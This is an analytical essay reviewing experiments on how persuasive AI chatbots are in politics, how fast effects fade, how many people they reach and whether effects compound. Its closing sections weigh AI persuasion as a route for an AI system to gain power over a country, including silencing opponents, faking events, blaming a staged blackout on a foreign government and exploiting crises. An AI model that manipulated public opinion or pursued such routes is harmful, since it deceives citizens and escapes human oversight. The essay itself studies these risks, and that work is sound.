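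Baum and colleagues stress that such effects can last a week or more, and some did. A Fox article against legalising marijuana still had a clear effect after two weeks. But the two experiments on technology companies tested eight effects in total, and only two were distinguishable from zero a week later.

### What a conversation with AI does

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of AI experiments. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved people's opinions by 9.4 scale points compared with a control group.

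The researchers also tested what made an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra scale points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The instructions tell the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
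| The model gets personal details about the user | 0.4 |

Combining the most persuasive options would move people an estimated 15.9 scale points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. Using personal details made messages only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much alarm there has been about tailored political messages.

Much of the effect does not depend on conversation. A 200-word message from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, moved readers by 6.9 scale points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no evidence that interaction or tailoring did better than one generic message. That study was much smaller, so it could easily have missed a three-point advantage.

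Arguments seem to move people less on well-known candidates than on policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for a candidate before elections in three countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 scale points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump years earlier, which may explain much of the difference between countries.

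Some of these people also changed how they said they would vote. Americans, including those who already preferred the chatbot's candidate, were 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. In Canada the gains were about five points for Mark Carney and seven for Pierre Poilievre.

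The 3.9-point effect is about four times what researchers had measured for television advertisements in 2016 and 2020. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) concludes that AI persuasion works on a different scale from ordinary campaigning. But comparing separate studies is risky because their participants and questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made the comparison within one experiment, which tried to win support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. A campaign video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and AI conversations raised it by 20.3.

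AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as the video. People also spent more time with the AI, since the video ran for 30 to 60 seconds and the chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven exchanges. The experiment can't show which would have been more persuasive if people had given both equal attention.

### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign video can't respond to its viewer, so it is a weak comparison for a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited human persuaders as a stronger comparison. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted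 with an AI about a non-political topic.

The humans ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champions:

- The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 survey workers, who had competed over four rounds to be the most persuasive.
- The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
- The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

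The best persuaders in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Immediate effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's effect was about 13 scale points. The most persuasive individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect four points lower. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some would probably have answered differently the second time anyway. AI's advantage over humans was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

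The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point on the scale, which could be chance. The last two rows of the table make the improvement look smaller than it was, because only the coached row compares debaters with AI in the same experiment. When both comparisons are made that way, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

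Making the AI write shorter, slower replies worked much better. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

So AI was no better than a well-prepared champion debater at choosing what to say in 50 words, but it was still better than most people. When held to human length and speed, it had about twice the effect of ordinary survey workers, though the two were tested in separate experiments.

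The format probably also exaggerated AI's lead over humans. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they managed only about 34 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a debater could deliver far more information by telephone than by typing. No experiment covered here tests AI against humans in speech.

### Facts or sheer volume

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from both of the large British studies that AI persuades by making many *claims*, meaning statements that a fact-checker could look up. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 scale points of persuasion. In the 2026 contest, unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted version made about 12. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans.

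Later claims seem to add less than earlier ones. In the 2026 contest, the 25 extra claims came with 4.2 extra scale points, or less than 0.2 per claim. The restriction also changed message length and waiting time, so it doesn't prove that claims were the cause. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Other experiments only partly support the idea that using facts makes chatbots more persuasive. When Lin and colleagues told a chatbot campaigning for Poilievre to avoid facts, it increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.2. The same instruction made no detectable difference to voting intentions for Carney or the two Polish candidates. Chen and colleagues copied the fact-heavy instructions from the 2025 study and found no benefit overall. The instructions raised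 the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

Chen and colleagues also rated the conversations for ten tactics. Conversations in which the chatbot cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Those in which it urged people to act, for instance by calling their representative, were much more persuasive, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already sounds convinced. The volume of material an AI can produce almost certainly helps it persuade. It is less clear whether the material has to be factual, or whether more of it helps every model.

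In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 2025 study, an AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but it rated about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions as inaccurate. One model instructed to invent information made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

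Nearly the opposite happened in the canvassing trials, where arguments failed and personal stories worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to imitate that style of canvassing, the models did worse than when they were told only to be persuasive. This may be because people don't believe a machine has a story to share. The canvassers were also trying to reduce prejudice against a group of people, while most of the AI models were arguing about policies.

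### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. The experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with AI of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

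These large effects are poor evidence that people changed their minds. Signing rose most among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed most among people who didn't. Of the eight approaches, the fact-heavy one was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. A campaign could therefore use AI to collect many more signatures without changing poll results.

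Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects on attitudes poorly predict effects on behaviour, because the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. But even with 15 versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible.

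The fourth experiment in the 2026 contest also measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave 21p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. An extra 21p is a small sacrifice, so the result may be a poor guide to larger donations or voting.

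### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9.

The table compares this with the other follow-ups. The American election figure comes from the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the study by Lin and colleagues.

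| Persuasion | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News clip on technology companies | 13 percentage points | 1 week | About 15% |
| GPT-4o on British political issues | About 9 scale points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on Harris and Trump | 1.5 to 3.9 scale points | Over a month | About a third |
| AI in the 2026 contest | 12.9 scale points | 10 months (median) | 14% |
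| Humans in the 2026 contest | 7.3 scale points | 10 months (median) | 5% |
| AI asking for donations | 21p of £1 | 4.5 months (median) | None detectable |

AI probably still had an effect after ten months, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The plausible range is 0.4 to 3.3 scale points, or 3% to 26% of the initial effect. The human persuaders' remaining effect was estimated at 0.4 points and could easily be zero. AI's lead over them shrank from 5.6 points at the start to 1.5 after ten months. The human estimate is too imprecise to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer than persuasion by people, although AI's estimated retention was higher.

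Most of the loss seems to come early. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months. The 14% that remained in the 2026 contest therefore suggests a rapid drop followed by a much slower one, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies and models. Similarly, in an experiment that Baum and colleagues describe, the effect of newspaper opinion articles halved within ten days and then held steady for up to a month. This is roughly what one would expect if most people drift back to a settled disposition and a few change permanently.

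Belief in conspiracy theories may be different. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reported that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded two months later. Perhaps it is harder to return to a specific factual belief after hearing it refuted than to return to an opinion on policy. People also keep encountering reasons in everyday life to go back to an old political opinion.

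### Whether repeated conversations add up

Retention of 14% would matter less if people talked to a persuasive AI every week and the effects added up. Whether they add up is one of the least understood questions in the field.

Baum and colleagues tried to test whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. They compared people who read a partisan article about marijuana in each of two weeks with people who read one only in the second week. The test needed so many combinations of articles that no group had more than 148 people, and the result was too imprecise to be of much use. Two Fox articles could have had nearly six times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction.

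Baum and colleagues had to measure the difference between two small effects, which sampling error easily obscures. Even if the second article is as powerful as the first, which they consider optimistic, detecting the difference reliably would take 33,083 people in their original design and 11,028 in a simpler version with a single news channel. It would take even more if the second article adds less than the first, and the earlier studies they review suggest that it adds less or nothing.

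They conclude that such an experiment is out of reach for most researchers. It is feasible in AI research, where Hackenburg and colleagues recruited seven times the smaller number. AI conversations also have larger immediate effects than news articles, so testing whether those effects accumulate should require fewer people.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt so far to measure the effect of repeated conversations with an AI. In it, 770 Italians each talked to one AI model about one of three topics (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session they reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The resulting 3,080 conversations can show how people's reactions change from week to week. But because no group had fewer conversations, the data can't show whether four move opinion further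 than one. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and never let them change the subject, which is a different task from winning them over to one side.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary life

Nearly all the AI results come from people who had signed up for paid online surveys. Participants in the 2026 contest earned about £12 an hour and had set the time aside. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges with their full fee but continued for seven on average. This shows that the conversations could hold people's attention once they had started, but not how many people would start one at home, unpaid and with other things to do.

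Even among volunteers, interest runs out. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the Italian study, only 814 finished all four conversations.

The people who take part may also be easier to persuade than those who don't. Weighting the 2025 sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results, but this can't correct for people's willingness to talk to a chatbot about politics. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* raised this objection and added that cynicism and distraction could weaken the effect in a real campaign.

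Some participants may have told researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness would not last for months. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 scale points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 that disappeared, which could have been real persuasion that wore off or partly a wish to be agreeable. The donations and signatures are better evidence that participants meant what they said, because people had to give money or sign their names.

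People in these experiments also heard only one side. During an election or a public argument, the other side would reply, possibly with its own AI, and friends and news reports would influence people in different directions. People might also become more wary. Participants in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning beforehand helps protect people, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not, by itself, reduced its effect.

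Studies of persuasion by humans suggest that the setting might matter a lot. The campaign video in Chen and colleagues' experiment moved paid participants by 13.5 percentage points within minutes. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, where voters met campaign messages in their ordinary lives, the average effect in general elections was zero. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first measured support for a little-discussed policy straight away and the second measured choices between candidates. But no comparable field experiment has yet tested AI conversations on people who never signed up for a study, so nobody knows how much of their effect would remain in ordinary life.

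## From one conversation to a change in national opinion

Experiments show how far a conversation moves the people who have it. To predict what happens to a whole country, a forecaster also has to know how many people will have that conversation, how much of the effect will last and how much ground the other side will win back. As a formula:

$$\text{change in the average} = \text{reach} \times \text{immediate effect} \times \text{retention} - \text{opposing persuasion}$$

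*Reach* is the share of the population that has the conversation or sees the advertisement. Everyone else counts as unmoved. The last term is the movement that the other side's efforts cancel.

### A worked example

In the 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders, AI moved people by 12.9 scale points, of which 1.9 remained after a median of ten months. If 20% of adults each had one such conversation and nobody argued the other side, the national average would immediately rise by 0.20 × 12.9 ≈ 2.6 points. Ten months later, 0.20 × 1.9 ≈ 0.4 points would remain.

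The same calculation can estimate how many adults an AI would have to talk to each year to match a past change in opinion. Support for same-sex marriage in the General Social Survey grew by 1.76 percentage points a year. If one conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 scale points, an AI would have to talk to 1.76 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 93% of adults every year to add 1.76 scale points. To match the survey's median question, which moved by 0.24 points a year, it would have to talk to only 13% of adults. Both figures are very rough, because the lasting effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 scale points.

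| Yearly change to match | Reach needed if 0.4 scale points last | If 1.9 last | If 3.3 last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (median question) | 60% | 13% | 7% |
| 1.76 (same-sex marriage) | Over four conversations per adult | 93% | 53% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the whole country would respond like paid volunteers, that any effect left after ten months never fades, and that next year's conversation works as well as this year's. They also treat a scale point as if it were a percentage point of support.

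If another 15% of adults talk to an equally persuasive AI arguing the other side, the immediate gain falls from 2.6 scale points to 0.6. That estimate simply subtracts one effect from the other, which may be wrong. People who hear both cases might end up anywhere, and the contest gave each person only one persuader per conversation. Equal access to AI also wouldn't guarantee that the two sides cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

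### Scale points and percentage points of support

Suppose average agreement with a policy rises by ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone went from 60 to 70, a yes-or-no poll would show no change, because they all supported the policy already. If one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved, support in the poll would rise by ten percentage points. If everyone went from 45 to 55, support would rise from 0% to 100%. When everyone moves by the same amount, the change in the poll depends on how many people start just below the midpoint.

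In the 2026 contest, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI. If half the country opposes a policy and 20% of adults have the conversation, up to 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.48 ≈ 4.8% of the public would switch to supporting it, compared with a rise of 2.6 scale points in the average. The true gain would be smaller, because some of these people would have changed their answer anyway when asked again, and a few supporters may have switched to opposing it.

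*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured how a chatbot's arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition fees changed both average support and the share of people in favour. Average support for immigrants' access to college rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, about 9% of the scale's range, and the share in favour of in-state fees rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the gains were 0.206 points (about 5% of the range) and about five percentage points.

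The average shows 57% of the effect surviving, while the share in favour shows less than 40%. Part of the difference may arise because the average covers three questions and the share covers only one. Another possible reason is that the people who most easily switched to being in favour had started close to the dividing line and soon drifted back.

The 93% in the worked example could therefore be too high. It holds if each lasting scale point corresponds to one percentage point of support, as in the five-week results. If each corresponded to two, reaching 46% of adults a year would be enough.

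### How many people a persuader could reach

About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew report described in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Far fewer use one for politics or current affairs. The Next Web (2026) reports that 13% use chatbots for news. In an August 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never.

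Even an election campaign did not attract many more users. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the elections in October 2026, just before the midterms. In May, a Change Research poll had found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The poll recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, so it may have over-represented heavy internet users. But *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) adds that many more voters were likely to see AI-written summaries at the top of their search results.

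If everyone in Pew's 8% had a conversation as persuasive as those in the contest, all pushing the same way, the national average would move by 1.0 scale point at once and by 0.15 after ten months. If everyone who has ever used a chatbot had such a conversation, the average would still be 0.9 points higher or lower after ten months, which is about half as much as opinion on same-sex marriage moved per year. Ordinary chatbot use should have a smaller effect, since most people are asking questions of a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them.

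A persuader can also contact people directly instead of waiting for them to open a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Campaigns send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, though most recipients presumably don't reply.

#### What it costs to start a conversation

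The 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues is the most concrete attempt to estimate what it costs to reach people. It follows the first two steps of Zaller's model, receiving a message and accepting it. The researchers tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a political chatbot and compared the cost with that of showing a video advertisement on YouTube. They assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, as in their experiment.

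| Method | Cost per person persuaded | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $100 | 21,000 people from 42 million viewers |
| Facebook-style advertisement inviting people to chat | $74 | Not estimated |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $53 | 57,000 from 130 million adults |
| Paid survey site | $48 | 5,500 from all 110,000 American users |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but few people wanted to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, 73 (0.9%) sent it more than one message. At that rate, if half of all American adults saw the offer, about 0.4% of adults would talk to the chatbot. It would change the minds of 57,000 people, or about 0.02% of adults. The framework counts these people as votes, although they would have changed their minds about a policy.

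The cost comparison also relies on assumptions that heavily favour the chatbot. People in a survey have to watch the video advertisement, whereas at home they can ignore it, so the researchers asked 12 specialists how much of its effect would survive outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and made no reduction for the chatbot. With the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Applying the median to the chatbot as well would raise its cost to at least $340 per person.

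Chatbots have become more persuasive since then, but not nearly enough to close a gap of that size. In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI's biggest lead over a campaign video was on the minimum wage, where its effect was a little over twice the video's (13.6 percentage points compared with an estimated 5.9).

#### Exposure and persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the British AI experiments, argues that research on mass persuasion has focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin observes that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience will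 therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

The AI experiments fit this argument. In the 2026 contest, AI had less than three times the effect of ordinary survey workers and less than twice that of professional canvassers. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI and reached half as many people would have slightly less effect overall.

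In another essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin adds that many more people will sit through a 15- or 30-second advertisement than will discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes. The conversation may also replace other persuasion. Nearly every experiment compares AI with no persuasion at all, but a campaign might otherwise have shown the same person a video. On tuition fees, switching from the video to AI would gain 6.8 percentage points (20.3 minus 13.5), only a third of AI's effect compared with no persuasion.

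Tappin's argument is based on the audiences content has reached so far, so it doesn't show that persuasive AI will always have a small audience. A company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need to pay to reach them. If it gave its chatbot a slant, the slant could reach a large share of the public within a day. By Tappin's reasoning, such a company could have more influence than a campaign with a more persuasive model but no audience.

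### Whether repeated conversations add up

The discussion so far has considered one conversation per person. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week could have 50 in a year, and the effect on national opinion would depend on whether the effects of those conversations add up.

Suppose an effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, which is called exponential decay. To fall from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 in ten months, it must keep about 83% of its size each month:

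$$\left(\frac{1.9}{12.9}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.826$$

Now suppose a person has one conversation a month and each adds a full 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier ones. The total just after each conversation climbs towards

$$12.9 \times (1 + 0.826 + 0.826^2 + \dots) = \frac{12.9}{1 - 0.826} \approx 74$$

Someone who starts at 50 on a scale that ends at 100 can't move 74 points, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

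A faster steady decay would lower the total. If about 40% of the remaining effect lasted through each month, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for the first month in a 2025 study, the total would settle at 21.5 points.

But the follow-ups suggest that the effect shrinks quickly and then a small part of it lasts, which makes it even less plausible that the effects of repeated conversations simply add up. If every monthly conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the total would grow by about 23 points each year without levelling off. So whichever way the effects fade, later conversations must eventually add less than the first one did.

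The table shows how much the results depend on where that happens. For someone who starts at 50 and has a conversation every month, it gives the change just after a conversation. It also gives the change in the national average if 20% of adults do the same.

| What repeated conversations do | Change in each person (scale points) | Change in the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds in full, and 83% survives each month | 74 (impossible) | 14.8 |
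| Each closes about a quarter of the remaining distance to full agreement, and 83% survives each month | 33 | 6.7 |
| Each adds in full, and 40% survives each month | 21.5 | 4.3 |
| Each only restores the original effect | 12.9 | 2.6 |

In the last row, repetition stops the effect from fading but doesn't increase it. That could still matter a great deal, because a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day.

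The effect could also be smaller than in the last row, because repetition can put people off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for climate policies among people who trusted scientific authority, but it made the messages more tiring to read and reduced support among those who distrusted it. If AI conversations worked the same way, monthly contact could move two halves of a country further apart in their opinions without changing the national average.

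These messages were fixed, though. A chatbot can change its arguments each time, so it might take longer to bore people, at least until it ran out of good arguments. It's hard to predict from theory when boredom would set in. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (Skurka and Keating, 2024) says that theories of repeated exposure have largely failed to specify how negative reactions develop.

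No experiment has yet shown after how many conversations about an issue further ones stop adding to the effect. People in the 2026 contest could come back for several sessions, but within each experiment every session covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repetition to future work. A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, two, four or twelve conversations about the same issue, then measure everyone's opinion on the same later date. The larger AI studies had enough participants for such a test, judging by the sample sizes that Baum and colleagues calculated for news articles.

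### Whether persuasion spreads from person to person

The formula also leaves out people who never talk to the AI but hear its arguments from someone who did. The national effect could be much larger than an estimate based on reach if those listeners change their minds too, or smaller if they argue back.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a related kind of influence, in which AI edits what people write to one another. The researchers first asked nine language models to improve posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models tended to shift the opinions expressed anyway, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

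The researchers then worked out what would happen if such a slant ran through a social network. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions by mixing two things: the opinion they started with, which has weight *λ*, and the opinions of the people they follow, as edited by the AI. In the simplest version, everyone has the same *λ* and the influence people exert balances the influence they receive. The average opinion then moves by the AI's average slant on a single round of edits, multiplied by

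$$\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(1 - m)}$$

where *m* measures how closely the edited opinion follows the original (at 1, the AI changes nothing). If *m* is 0.9 and people give their starting opinion a weight of only 0.1, the network multiplies the slant by 4.7. If they give it a weight of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9, so the final shift is slightly smaller than the slant itself.

The largest effects came from simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, in which 60% of users let the AI edit their posts. Average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off slant. The simple formula gives a multiplier that large only if people give their starting opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less. People that easily led would be unusual, because respondents in long-running panels often return to their old answers.

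The 8.9 multiplier applies to the slight slant of an edit, and it includes the effect of repetition, because the AI edits its users' opinions again at every step. Multiplying the 12.9 scale points from a persuasive conversation by 8.9 would therefore be a mistake, and would give 115 points on a 100-point scale. The model's steps also don't correspond to days or months, so it can't be used to estimate how fast opinion would move.

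Other simulations give very different answers. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) used the same basic Friedkin-Johnsen model of social influence and found only gradual shifts, with little difference between weakly and strongly biased agents. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 80 AI agents joined an online discussion among 200 simulated people. The share opposed to capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, but the share opposed to feminism rose by only half a percentage point.

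A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them matter most. The network model shows that a slant too small to notice in any one post could matter if it affected most posts and people were easily led by their friends, but it can't show how easily led people are. In He and colleagues' study, even the simulated people were language models, each given a starting view and a measure of how much its views should vary, both taken from the records of real Reddit users. Simulated people can also have a slant of their own. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, average opinion on vaccine mandates shifted noticeably even when the researchers had set the agents' bias to zero.

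## Whether past rates limit how fast AI could move the public

People who study how an AI system could gain power over a country compare the possible routes partly by speed, because a slow attempt leaves more time to stop it. A cyberattack might take hours or days. One argument that persuasion would take far longer rests on the polling record:

1. Polls show how fast mass opinion can move when people try hard to move it.
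2. On contested issues, lasting change has rarely exceeded one or two percentage points a year without a major event or a change of position by political leaders.
3. AI faces the same limits as human persuaders, because people have little attention to spare, distrust many sources and hear from the other side.
4. Taking power by persuasion requires moving mass opinion.

If all four are true, raising support for a position from 30% to 60% would take 15 years at two points a year and 30 years at one. This would hold whether the AI was acting alone or people were using it.

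The comparison slightly favors cyberattacks over persuasion. An attack may take hours or days once it begins, but attackers can spend months preparing, and shutting down a country's computers isn't the same as governing it. Still, if the premises hold, the gap between days and decades is so large that these corrections hardly matter.

### Persuasion without an opponent

The rate of change in polls reflects the net effect of rival campaigns that partly cancel each other out. Suppose one side's campaign would raise support for a policy by six points a year if unopposed, and the other side's would lower it by five. Polls would show support rising by one point a year. If AI made the first side's campaign 50 percent more effective, support would rise by four points a year, or by nine if the other side also stopped campaigning. Slow change in the polls could therefore conceal large opposing effects,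 and a modest advantage for one side could make opinion change several times faster.

Randomised trials can partly test whether strong opposing forces are cancelling out, because people hear the same opponents whether or not they get extra messages. If the forces were strong, extra messages from one side should have a large effect. They don't in general elections, judging by Kalla and Broockman's average of zero. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites another trial, in which 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. However, the quoted result concerns turnout, so it is weaker evidence about opinion than it looks.

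Most voters in a general election already know which side they prefer. On less familiar issues, each side's influence on opinion could be larger, but these trials don't measure it.

A persuader with enough power could also silence its opponents. In a comment on Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), one reader suggested that AI could make censorship about a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor could do the work of hundreds or thousands. The nearest case in the polling record is Russia, where the share of people with a good opinion of the United States rose by 32 points in 11 months after state television changed its tone. Television wasn't the only possible cause, but if it accounted for only a quarter of the rise, it still moved opinion by eight points in less than a year, several times the supposed limit.

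### Events and leaders as shortcuts

A limit of one or two points a year is slightly too low even for ordinary politics. Support for same-sex marriage rose by three points a year for nine years, and support for legal marijuana rose by 2.4 points a year for 12 years. The argument allows for faster change when leaders are changing position, as they were on gay rights, but it is less clear that this exception covers marijuana. Three points a year is a safer ceiling, and at that rate a 30-point rise would still take ten years.

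The exception for events and leaders is a bigger problem, because a persuader could try to use both.

Opinion about AI itself shows that events other than wars can also move the public quickly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that in November 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% by early August 2023, a rise of 14 points in under eight months. Most of the movement came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. The share who are more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, so a fast change on a new subject can also last.

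AI could produce convincing footage of an event that never happened, but Simon and Altay argue that people judge a video mainly by who vouches for it. A shaky phone clip shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. By their account, the public accepted that Russia had invaded Ukraine because sources they trusted agreed that it had. Anyone using AI to fake an invasion would have to fool those sources too, and keep fooling them while reporters tried to reach the scene.

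A false explanation of a real event would be harder to expose. If an AI cut off a city's electricity and made it look like the work of a foreign government, journalists could confirm the blackout and still blame the wrong country. Officials have misled the public about real events before, as with the Gulf of Tonkin incident. But an AI that did this would already have carried out a cyberattack, so persuasion would not be a separate route to power.

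Waiting for a crisis and exploiting it would be simpler. The wait could last years, since nobody can schedule a financial crash or a war between other countries, but once a crisis came, opinion could move within weeks. Many such changes fade within a year, which would defeat a plan that needed lasting support but not one that needed only to get an emergency law passed.

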